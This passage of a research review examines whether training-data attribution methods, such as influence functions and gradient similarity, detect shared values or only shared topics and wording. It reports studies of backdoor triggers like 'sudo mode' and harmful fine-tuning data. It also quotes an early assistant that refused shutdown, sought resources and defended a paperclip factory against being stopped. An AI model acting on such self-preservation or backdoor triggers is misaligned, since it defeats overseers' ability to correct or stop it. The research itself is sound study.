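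In one experiment, researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data and looked for the source of a harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, the gradient methods were right 92.5 to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When 8% was harmful, their accuracy fell to between 0.1 and 7.3%, while comparing activations still reached 97.7%. Picking examples at random would have been right about 8% of the time, so something was pushing harmless examples up the gradient rankings. For a query about insider trading, two of the gradient methods returned an explanation of linear regression. Gradient length may be part of the cause, since the plain method used dot products, which depend on length, instead of cosines. On Mistral, the top result from comparing activations was nearly always harmful, but the method placed only 16% of the harmful examples near the top.

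The second test checked whether a query's top result belonged to the same class. On Llama 2, the gradient methods scored 98 to 99% for ten kinds of arithmetic problem, but only 14 to 39% for ten kinds of grammatical change and 27 to 33% for five emotions. The third test used backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that trigger harmful answers. The gradient methods found an example with the right phrase 72 to 73% of the time when the data contained one trigger, and 26 to 43% when it contained five.

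These tests assume that the examples in the expected group caused the behaviour. This is reasonable for harmful data, because fine-tuning on the mixture raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to over 90%, while fine-tuning on harmless data alone left it at 0.48%. The assumption is less certain for the other tests, though Li and colleagues retrained models on the examples each method selected in the second test. The activation method's selections produced better models for emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

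One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping overwhelms the Hessian, so its inverse is close to the identity matrix and the correction does almost nothing. Their argument works for directions whose curvature is small compared with the damping. But many gradients are largest in directions of high curvature, so the correction can change the score a great deal even if the Hessian has few such directions.

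Their second explanation is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient methods varied from checkpoint to checkpoint. The third is that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights a distance of about 0.13, yet only the harmful kind made the model unsafe. But this compares only distances, and influence scores depend on direction. The two fine-tuned models were about 0.18 apart, as expected if they had moved at right angles to each other, so the weights may well have reflected the difference in behaviour.

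### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

Later tests gave mixed results, and some methods that don't use gradients failed too. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee studied habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples with EK-FAC, with classifiers based on activations, and with another language model that read each example. For most habits, deleting the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retraining did no better than deleting the same number at random.

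Even removing every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the model's use of bold. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had picked up these habits before fine-tuning, and almost any assistant-like data brings them out. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception, and their methods also worked better on a narrow set of harmful financial advice.

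Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the selected examples are unimportant or whether deleting them is just a weak way to use them. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples, with 300 such questions as queries. They took the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it. They deleted these examples, counted them twice, or replaced their responses, then retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

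Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing more examples didn't help. Replacing the responses worked much better. The largest model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 60% when the top examples received abstaining responses, and to 63% when the bottom examples did. Rewriting random examples raised it only to 50%. The model also became somewhat more likely to abstain when it should have answered.

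Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test in which a higher score means safer behaviour, the model scored 0.841 before any changes to its data:

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
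| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal. Rewriting those examples as compliance cut the score in half, but part of that drop comes from the new responses, regardless of which examples are rewritten. On WildJailbreak, another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.346, almost as low as the 0.334 from rewriting the highest-scoring examples.

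The success of rewriting shows that the scores identified examples where a different response would affect the behaviour. It doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting adds new content to the data. Both ends of the ranking contained many unanswerable questions. One of the top examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give one. One of the bottom examples asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar, and the response confidently compared them. The size of the score seems to have reflected the kind of question, and its sign whether the response abstained. When Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in the bottom examples with abstentions and rescored them with the same model, the scores changed from negative to positive.

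In the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by plain gradient dot products or cosines. For encouraging abstention, selecting by the size of the EK-FAC score and ignoring its sign worked about as well as using the signed score. This again suggests that the method was finding relevant questions more than a particular kind of response.

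### Why the effects of similar examples don't add up

The usual score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. This assumes each example has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Suppose the loss on a query is ½(1 − x)², where x is a single weight that starts at 0, and each of two identical texts raises x by 0.5. The gradient at the start predicts that each text will lower the loss by 0.5, or 1.0 in total. But the loss starts at only 0.5. The first text lowers it by 0.375 and the second by the remaining 0.125.

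Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by including the curvature of the query's loss. If uᵢ is the curvature-corrected gradient of example i and H_B is the Hessian of the query's loss, the change in that loss when a group S is added is approximately

−(1/n) g(B) · Σᵢ uᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · H_B uⱼ,

with both sums running over the group. The first part is the usual sum of scores. The second compares every pair of examples and is positive when they change the query's loss in similar ways, which reduces the predicted benefit of adding both. In the example above, it is 0.5, exactly the amount by which the simple sum was too high. When a group is removed, the first part changes sign and the second doesn't. The simple sum therefore underestimates the damage from removing a group of similar, helpful examples.

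In tests that retrained small models without groups of similar examples, the correction improved the rank correlation with the measured effects by as much as 0.67. Heo and colleagues then used it to choose about 13,500 of 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B, penalising examples that resembled those already chosen. Models trained on this selection averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random examples, 61.2 for examples chosen by LESS, which selects by gradient cosine, and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual scores. The examples most similar to a query can make a poor training set because they are also too similar to one another.

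A summed score can also hide opposing effects within a group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a total near zero may come from many weak effects or from strong ones that cancel. For example, if half the essays in a collection argue for whipping horses and half argue against it, their total influence on a question about whipping could be close to zero even if every essay had a strong effect. Choi, Heo and colleagues cluster a group's members by how each would move the weights, which shows the opposing contributions separately. In small models, they also found that the simple sum tended to be less accurate when the members' scores varied more. They measured accuracy against the response function of Bae and colleagues, so this isn't evidence about retraining.

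## How to tell a shared value from a shared topic

A retraining test can show that a set of texts affects a model's behaviour, but not whether their wording, topic, task or values caused the effect. To find out, a researcher needs texts that share one of these properties but not the others.

### Form, topic, task type and value content

A text's form is its wording, grammar, layout and style. Its topic is what it is about, regardless of the attitude it expresses. Its task type is the kind of operation it performs, such as arithmetic, classification or editing. Task type matters mostly in fine-tuning data, where each response answers a request. A text's value content, or stance, is its attitude toward what is good, bad, permitted or owed.

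Three invented essays show how texts can share a topic or a value without sharing both. Essay A begins, "Factory farming is wrong. A hen in a cage suffers every day of her life, and cheaper eggs can't justify that." Essay B begins, "Factory farming is right. A hen in a cage eats every day of her life, and cheaper eggs help poor families." Essay C begins, "No profit could excuse the slave trade, which treated human beings as cargo."

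Essays A and B share a topic and much of their wording but reach opposite verdicts. A and C have different topics and almost no words in common, but both reject making others suffer for gain. All three have the same task type, since each argues for a moral conclusion. If a user asked an assistant to correct the spelling in A, the response would repeat A's words and verdict, but the task would be editing, and the assistant would not be endorsing the verdict.

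Computational linguists have long treated stance as separate from topic. *TATA* (2023) describes stance detection as identifying a text's attitude towards a particular target. It notes that this attitude often depends heavily on the topic, so classifiers perform poorly on topics missing from their training data. It therefore trains two kinds of embedding, one that reflects topic and one that should reflect stance on any topic.

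An essay's stance for or against its subject is still a cruder property than the value it expresses. An essay against wind turbines because they spoil the landscape opposes its subject, as essay C does, but the two share no moral view. An essay praising the abolitionists favors its subject, yet it expresses the same moral view as C.

### Why similarity might follow topic

The loss on an essay is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients. Most of the tokens in essays A and B, such as "hen", "cage", "eggs" and "the", depend on the subject or on ordinary grammar, and few depend on the verdict. If every token contributed about equally, topic and wording would make up most of the gradient, and an essay's nearest neighbours would be other texts on its topic, whichever side they took. This is an inference from the form of the loss, not an experimental finding, and any of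 its premises could fail.

An early experiment also supports this. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured the effect of training directly instead of approximating it with gradients. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on a few short sentences with made-up words, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev". Training barely changed the probability of the conclusion that a klarbu has a greev, or of its negation. Across their tests, the effects depended strongly on the words in a sentence and only weakly on its meaning. The model handled the same sentences much better when they appeared in the prompt. But the test required the model to combine two new facts about made-up things, which is harder than learning a verdict on a familiar subject.

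The number of topic tokens matters less than whether their gradients point the same way. If 400 tokens each push the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 4. If the directions are unrelated, the total is about 0.2. An appendix to *LESS* (2024), a paper on selecting fine-tuning data, considers a model in which every token's gradient is a fixed part, set for example by the text's topic, plus independent noise. In a long text the noise would average out and leave the fixed part. According to the appendix, though, the noise is probably not independent, because the tokens in a text are related to one another. The fixed part also need not reflect only topic. An essay that argues one side for a thousand words expresses its stance throughout, in its examples, verbs and adjectives, and the gradients from those words could add up too.

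Two answers can reach opposite conclusions using nearly the same vocabulary. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, built 50 test items on animal welfare, each with one answer that favours the animals and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. On average, the overlap between the two answers' animal-welfare vocabulary was 0.94, where 1 means they use exactly the same words. Brazilek and Dunn designed the answers to match, so this result doesn't show that opposite conclusions usually share this much vocabulary.

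#### Well-predicted tokens add little

Tokens don't contribute equally. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss on a token, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

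At the model's outputs, the gradient of the negative log-odds always has a length between 1 and √2. The ordinary gradient is this gradient multiplied by one minus the token's probability. Its length is therefore at most 0.014 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and at least 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2, which is more than 50 times as long. The effect on the weights also depends on how the outputs respond to changes in them, but a single surprising word can outweigh many predictable ones.

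Predictable tokens add little to the gradient, which weakens the argument from counting tokens. In an essay on factory farming, "farming" is easy to predict after "factory", so it adds little. The verdict may be harder to predict and contribute more than its share of the tokens. But once the first sentence has called factory farming wrong, further condemnation is easier to predict, so later expressions of the same stance add less. When an assistant corrects the spelling in essay A, it can copy nearly everything from the prompt, so most of the gradient may come from the corrections.

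Yu and colleagues also found that a document's total score can hide the contribution of a few decisive tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on fictitious facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value. They then checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught each fact. In one set-up with 50 facts and 50 documents for each, plain gradient dot products recovered 1% of the right documents. Scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to negative log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two changes raised it to 100%.

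The gradients therefore contained the relevant information, but adding up every token hid it. The same could be true of stance if a few words express the verdict, but keeping only ten tokens would discard most of the evidence if the verdict is spread across the whole essay. In another test by Yu and colleagues, which used facts from an existing benchmark, keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference once they had switched to negative log-odds.

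#### Curvature and layers can change the balance

Even if topic dominates the raw gradient, curvature correction could raise the weaker directions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the paper on SOURCE, derives how much weight a direction with curvature σ should get after K training steps at learning rate η:

weight = (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in the ordinary influence function. In flat directions it levels off at ηK, which limits the boost to weak directions. This limit rises with the length of training.

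Flat directions contain useful information. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) found that influence functions restricted to the steepest directions were worse at predicting the results of retraining on subsets of the data. This doesn't mean the flat directions contain stance. If many texts in a corpus discuss farming and few judge it, topic might well be in the steeper directions, but in a corpus of heated arguments, stance could be there instead.

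The balance could also differ between layers, though the evidence is thin. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh and colleagues compared gradients of the word "not" in the embedding layer of a text classifier. The similarity was 0.34 for two sentences in which "not" was a negation, and −0.12 for two such sentences with different labels. It was close to zero for a sentence with "not only … but", where "not" negates nothing.

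A shared word can therefore raise or lower gradient similarity, depending on its role. A classifier's error comes from the label, which differed in the second pair. But a language model's error comes from the next token, which is often the same in essays A and B, so their shared words are more likely to push the weights the same way.

### Farming and slavery as vectors

A small example shows what would follow if the argument were right. Suppose gradients have only three directions that matter, all perpendicular and of length 1: one for farming, one for slavery and one for condemning. Let the essays have the gradients

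A = 3 farming + 1 condemn
B = 3 farming − 1 condemn
C = 3 slavery + 1 condemn.

The three gradients each have length √10. The dot product of A (the essay against factory farming) and B (the essay in favour of it) is 9 − 1 = 8, so their cosine is 0.8. The dot product of A and C (the essay against slavery) is 1, so their cosine is 0.1. A search for A's nearest neighbours would rank B far above C, even though all three gradients contain stance.

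Stance still affects the order within a topic. A neutral text on farming, whose gradient is 3 farming, would have a cosine of 0.95 with A, compared with 1 for a farming text that shares A's stance and 0.8 for one that opposes it. Among texts on slavery, a condemnation would score 0.1, a neutral history 0 and a defence −0.1. Someone who looked only at the top of the ranking would see only texts on farming and might conclude that the gradients contained no stance.

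Curvature correction could reverse the ranking. The essay on slavery, C, becomes more similar to A than B is once the curvature along the topic directions is more than 4.5 times the curvature along the condemning direction. At nine times, the corrected cosine is 0 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C. If the curvature is instead four times as high along the condemning direction, the cosines are 0.95 and 0.03, and stance barely affects them.

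The example also assumes that condemning factory farming and condemning slavery change the weights in the same direction, but a model might learn each as a separate opinion. The gradients of A and C would then have a cosine of zero, and no correction or choice of layer could reveal their shared value.

### What a contrastive query does

A contrastive query removes the topic by subtraction. In the example,

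A − B = 2 condemn.

The farming parts of the gradients cancel in this query. Its cosine is 0.32 with A, −0.32 with B and 0.32 with C, so it finds C, the essay against slavery, even though neither essay used to build the query mentions slavery. The cosines are small because each essay's gradient is still mostly topic, but their signs now match the essays' verdicts.

Subtracting the scores gives the same ranking as subtracting the gradients. C has a dot product of 1 with A and −1 with B, so the difference is 2. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract scores to isolate points of grammar. Bergson's scheme extends the idea from pairs to several responses, weighting them by a judge model's scores.

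The two gradients must have the same length. If A's gradient were twice as long, the difference would be 3 farming + 3 condemn. The difference would have a cosine of 0.45 with B and 0.22 with C, so B, the defence of factory farming, would rank above C, the attack on slavery. Scaling both gradients to unit length before subtracting prevents this.

The texts also have to match in everything except stance, because whatever else differs remains in the query. Suppose essay A is angry and essay B calm, and add a fourth direction for anger:

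A = 3 farming + 1 condemn + 1 anger
B = 3 farming − 1 condemn − 1 anger.

The difference used as the query is now 2 condemn + 2 anger. Its cosine with the gradient of an angry restaurant review (3 restaurants + 2 anger) is 0.39, while its cosine with the gradient of a calm essay against slavery (3 slavery + 1 condemn − 1 anger) is zero.

When two passages are matched very closely, the difference between their gradients may be mostly noise. Brazilek and Dunn had this problem when they used MAGIC on pairs of animal-welfare passages that differed in one linguistic feature, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. As they went from 100 pairs to 1,000, the measured effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They think the gradients within each pair were almost the same, so noise from the order of training dominated the difference.

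Averaging over many pairs helps if the noise is independent. Suppose every essay in the original example also has a random part of length 3. The cosine between a single A − B and essay C then falls from 0.32 to about 0.10. Averaging the differences from 100 pairs raises it to 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.23 for an essay with that much noise. If the pairs cover many topics, averaging also removes anything specific to arguments about farming.

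### Tests for a claim about values

The simplest test keeps the topic fixed and reverses the stance. If the query is an essay attacking factory farming, another attack should score higher than a defence. If attacks and defences score the same on average over many such essays, the method isn't detecting stance. If the attacks score higher, it is detecting something that goes with stance, which could be a value but could also be the word "cruel" or a familiar argument about cages. A high score for a defence is acceptable, because two essays on the same topic should have a lot in common.

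The stance also has to carry over to other topics. The right test compares an attack on slavery with a defence of slavery, scoring each for similarity to A, the attack on farming. Using B, the defence of farming, in place of the defence of slavery would bring topic back in, because B shares A's topic. If the attack on slavery scores higher than the defence, the two attacks have something in common beyond their subjects. If the method separates attacks from defences only on farming, it may be detecting just opinions about farming.

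Tone needs a separate check. An essay attacking animal-rights campaigners has a disapproving tone but agrees with B, and one praising the abolitionists has an approving tone but agrees with C. If the attack scores like A and the praise scores like B, the method is detecting disapproval rather than a moral view.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, provide a model for such an experiment, although they studied answer format and task. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets, so that any two could have a task in common without a format, or a format without a task. Topics and stances could take the place of tasks and formats. They also correct for noise, which would otherwise make every cosine look small:

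corrected similarity = mean cosine between sets / √(mean cosine within set 1 × mean cosine within set 2).

If the texts in each set have an average cosine of 0.04 with one another and 0.016 with those in the other set, the corrected similarity is 0.4. As a baseline for zero similarity, Kim and colleagues used the 280 pairs of datasets that share neither a task nor a format class. The corrected similarities of these pairs averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

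*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) separates attitude from subject in another way. It tests whether the gradient of a model's statement of how confident it is is more similar to the gradients of training examples related to the question's content or to those of examples related to expressions of confidence. A study of values could likewise test whether a text's gradient is more similar to those of texts on the same subject or to those of texts that express the same moral view about something else.

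If a difference between allies and opponents remains after their vocabulary is matched, shared words can't explain it. Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned models on passages with or without a given feature, then measured how well the models predicted animal-welfare texts. Moral vocabulary and hedging had strong effects, but these almost vanished when they built new pairs in which both passages used nearly the same animal-welfare words, so the models had been learning vocabulary rather than stance.

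A null result is harder to interpret, because words such as "cruel" are part of how people express a stance, and removing them may remove some of the stance. Answers with matched words can also still differ in grammar. In Brazilek and Dunn's test items, the answers that favour animals tend to be more declarative, and the others make more concessions.

A word-matching baseline shows whether gradients add anything to an ordinary text search. The usual choice is BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues found BM25 better than the gradient method TrackStar at retrieving sentences that state a given fact, although TrackStar's results did more to raise the probability of the right answer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BM25 did well throughout, while most gradient methods in their standard form did poorly.

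Researchers should apply the same contrast to the baseline as to the gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract BM25 scores as well, and they keep common words such as "not", which search engines often discard, because some of their pairs differ only in such words. If BM25 separates attacks on slavery from defences as well as the gradients do, the gradients provide no extra evidence of a shared value. Texts with matched vocabulary are especially useful because BM25 should do little better than guessing on them.

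The remaining question is whether the similarity affects behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues train one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the texts that have a given property. They use only queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, so that the removed texts are a plausible cause of the difference. This method is difficult to apply to values, because a filter may miss texts that express a stance indirectly, and a model can still learn from them.

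A smaller test would be to remove only the texts on slavery that the contrastive query ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure its judgement of factory farming. Two control runs would each remove the same number of texts on slavery, one choosing them at random and the other taking those that BM25 ranks highest. If only the first removal made the model more favourable to factory farming, that would be strong evidence that a value had carried over from one topic to another. If nothing changed, the gradients might still reflect stance, because the model could learn the same value from the remaining texts.

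The measure of judgement also has to separate stance from vocabulary. Brazilek and Dunn compare the probabilities a model gives to the two matched answers in each test item. Before any fine-tuning, both of their models preferred the answer that favours animals in 48 of the 50 items. Counting preferred answers would have left almost no room to detect an increase, so they measured how strongly the models preferred the answers that favour animals.

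## Shared wording, names and grammar

Wording and grammar are easier to test for than values, because a program can find every sentence that contains a given name or construction, but nobody can list every text that expresses a given moral view. Researchers have therefore measured quite precisely how much gradient similarity reflects shared words, names and sentence structure. In two studies, they also trained models on data with the relevant sentences removed.

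### Words and themes in small and large models

The earliest evidence from large models dates from 2023, when Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For most queries, they scored at least 10 million passages of pretraining data and read the highest-ranked ones.

In one query, a user asks for an AI assistant's consent to shut it down, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but little else. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. In the first, a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and in the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert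 encounters a snake.

Other queries showed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, one of the smallest model's top passages came from a lawsuit over the clips that secure an elevator car, while one of the largest model's was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group. For a joke biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies. Simple facts were an exception. When the query was that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often stated the fact.

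The clearest evidence that influence in larger models depends on more than shared words comes from translation. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size. Shared wording can't explain this, because an English passage has hardly any words in common with a Korean query.

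The examples that Grosse and colleagues published may look more thematic than the full rankings. They left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, though they couldn't tell whether such passages were errors or real influences. Several of the passages they printed ranked second, third or fourth.

On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model, but scores computed from only the upper, middle or lower third ranked different passages highest. In one query, an assistant was asked about its goals and replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, gather resources, and "survive and thrive". The top passage for the upper third was a business text about organisations that survive and thrive, and for the lower third it was an article about fake "superintelligent" video. For the middle third, it was an essay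 about a robot that disables its own off switch so that it can finish fetching coffee. A search that uses only the first or last layers may therefore find more shared wording than one that covers the whole network.

### Queries about an AI's wishes

The refusal to shut down and the answer about superintelligence both came from an early assistant that sometimes spoke like a rogue AI. In a third query, it planned to make as many paperclips as possible and to defend its factory against attempts to stop production. For the refusal, the largest model's top passages were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing and often wants to survive. For the other two queries, almost all were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating what it had read about such AIs, and considered this weak evidence against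 the idea that it was making its own plans.

The articles about risk help test whether influence reflects values. They warn against machines that seek power, while the assistant says it wants power. The subject is the same but the attitudes are opposite, so the similarity here seems to reflect subject rather than values. The stories about survival are harder to interpret because both their theme and the desire they express match the query. Separating the two would require similar stories in which an AI calmly accepts its end.

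The scores also came from pretrained models that were smaller than the assistant and had no fine-tuning. They can suggest why a model could produce such answers, but not why the finished assistant gave them.

### Word order

Influence depends on word order as well as on the words themselves. Grosse and colleagues made up the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and made the name the answer the model had to predict. They then wrote possible training sentences and measured the influence of each. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as it kept its meaning and the name came after the description. Changing the meaning reduced the influence.

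Putting the name first also reduced the influence, even though "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the same fact. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the presidency from this version, its influence stayed the same, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered for translations. On a query that translates English into Mandarin, a passage in which each English sentence was followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116. With each pair reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

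They suggest that this happens because a model builds its representation of earlier words starting in its lowest layers, and works out the exact next word in its highest. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then mainly change how the lower layers represent the name, whereas the query depends on how the upper layers predict the name. This is a hypothesis. Influence functions also describe only small changes around the final weights, so a full training run might still connect the two orders.

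So two texts that make the same claim can have rather different gradients. Two essays that share a moral view could also have different gradients if one states its verdict at the start and the other builds up to it.

### Word matching and the sources of facts

A plain word search has often been better than gradients at finding where a fact appears in the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on facts it hadn't already learned. BM25, the word-matching method, found the relevant training sentences more reliably than either TracIn or embeddings. Chang and colleagues later got a similar result when they compared BM25 with TrackStar on pretraining data.

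BM25 has an advantage in this kind of test because a sentence that states a fact usually names both of the things it connects, and BM25 can easily match those names. The test also counts any sentence that states the fact as correct, whether or not the model learned the fact from it. The sentences that gradient methods rank highly could be irrelevant, or they could be another source of the model's answer. To find out which, researchers would need a model trained without the supposed source.

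### Training with and without the relevant sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues trained such models, using versions of GPT-2 and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. They parsed the sentences automatically to find those containing any of four grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they trained models with and without the sentences containing it and, as described earlier, kept only the queries that depended on those sentences.

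They did the same with facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings of the question. Common Corpus contained few of the facts in their benchmark, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both things it connects. If one of the two was mentioned fewer than 30,000 times, they deleted every sentence that named it.

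For three of the four grammatical phenomena, the larger models did no better than guessing after the relevant sentences were removed. Existential "there" was the exception, perhaps because the filter missed some examples. Removing facts lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. The models got some questions right only after the deletions. For example, removing Warsaw from the data meant it was no longer a likely alternative to Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

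Sindlinger and colleagues then searched a sample of about 5 million sentences using plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They used contrastive queries, each made from a correct and an incorrect version of a sentence. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the phenomenon or state the fact. The table gives the best result for the models trained on the most text.

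| Property | Correct version | Incorrect version | Gradient methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 86% | Lower |
| Question structure (wh-islands) | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 30% | 100% |
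| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Germany. | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Germany. | 26% | Lower |

BM25 probably gets a perfect score on reflexives because the two versions differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting their scores leaves a search for the word "himself", and nearly every sentence with that word contains a reflexive. The same subtraction lowers BM25's score on facts. It cancels "Paris" and leaves only "France", so a sentence that names France alone scores about as well as one that names both. Without the subtraction, BM25 did substantially better on facts.

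For the gradient methods, subtracting the incorrect version was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. It made little difference for the other two phenomena or for facts, where using the correct version alone retrieved much the same sentences.

### What else the searches found

A sentence can be relevant without containing the grammatical phenomenon being tested. In the K-FAC results, most of the sentences that lacked the phenomenon had some part of it. In "the boy hurt his knee", for example, "his" must agree with "the boy", just as "himself" would. The models with the least training data had the highest precision on reflexives, while the others had more of these related sentences near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues connect this with Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models gave more abstract matches. Lower precision on this test may therefore mean that the model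 has learned from a wider range of sentences.

The sentences that did contain the phenomenon usually contained the query's own words too. Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", "ever" and "at all", normally need a negation or something similar. About 30% of the hits for these queries had a different item from the one in the query. The figure was 11.3% for existential "there" and under 3% for question structure and reflexives. K-FAC thus mostly found particular words in a particular grammatical role, and only sometimes the general pattern.

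For facts, gradient similarity mostly picked out sentences that shared a name with the fact. Among the top ten sentences from Wikipedia, 66% named only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% named both. Sentences that name only one are much more common in the corpus, so 19% may still be far above chance. Sentences that name only one can also affect the model's answer, because a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to produce the word, whether or not the text says what country the city is in.

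About 22% of the results had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these contained one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, which favours very short texts. Between 4 and 9% of the results applied the relation to a different answer, such as a sentence containing "Germany" and "capital of" for a query about France. Another 2 to 13% had only the relation's phrase and no relevant name.

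K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. All three methods used gradients of unit length, so differences in gradient length can't explain this ranking. Averaged over the whole sample, though, sentences with reflexives didn't reliably score above other sentences under plain gradients, or even under K-FAC, which corrects for curvature. The models were small, and each result came from a single training run.

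### Sentences that teach grammar indirectly

If related sentences help a model learn a grammatical rule, removing them should make the model worse at applying it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this with five models of 67 million weights, which they trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to score how much every training sentence strengthened a model's preference for the correct version in pairs like those above. They used hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, then selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, from the same starting weights and with the rest of the data in the same order.

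Accuracy on new pairs fell for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and it fell more than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon also reduced it less in the five cases where there were enough of them, though the model could still learn from the remaining sentences that contained it.

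Shared vocabulary explains only a little of this. Dai and colleagues measured each group's word overlap with the queries by its average BM25 score. The influential sentences scored 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as the random ones, but only about half as high as the group selected using BM25. Grammatical structure differed much more. The rules for each phenomenon consist of structural conditions, such as a relative clause inside the subject, and a sentence can meet only some of them. In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could compare the groups, the influential sentences met a median of 4.7 times as many conditions as the random sentences, and in nine of the 11 they also met more than the BM25 group.

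One of their examples shows that words and structure can be hard to separate, though. For a query about patients who didn't investigate "themselves", one of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The two sentences have a similar structure, but they also share a pronoun. BM25 gives little weight to common words, so the average score could be low even when sentences share the one word that matters.

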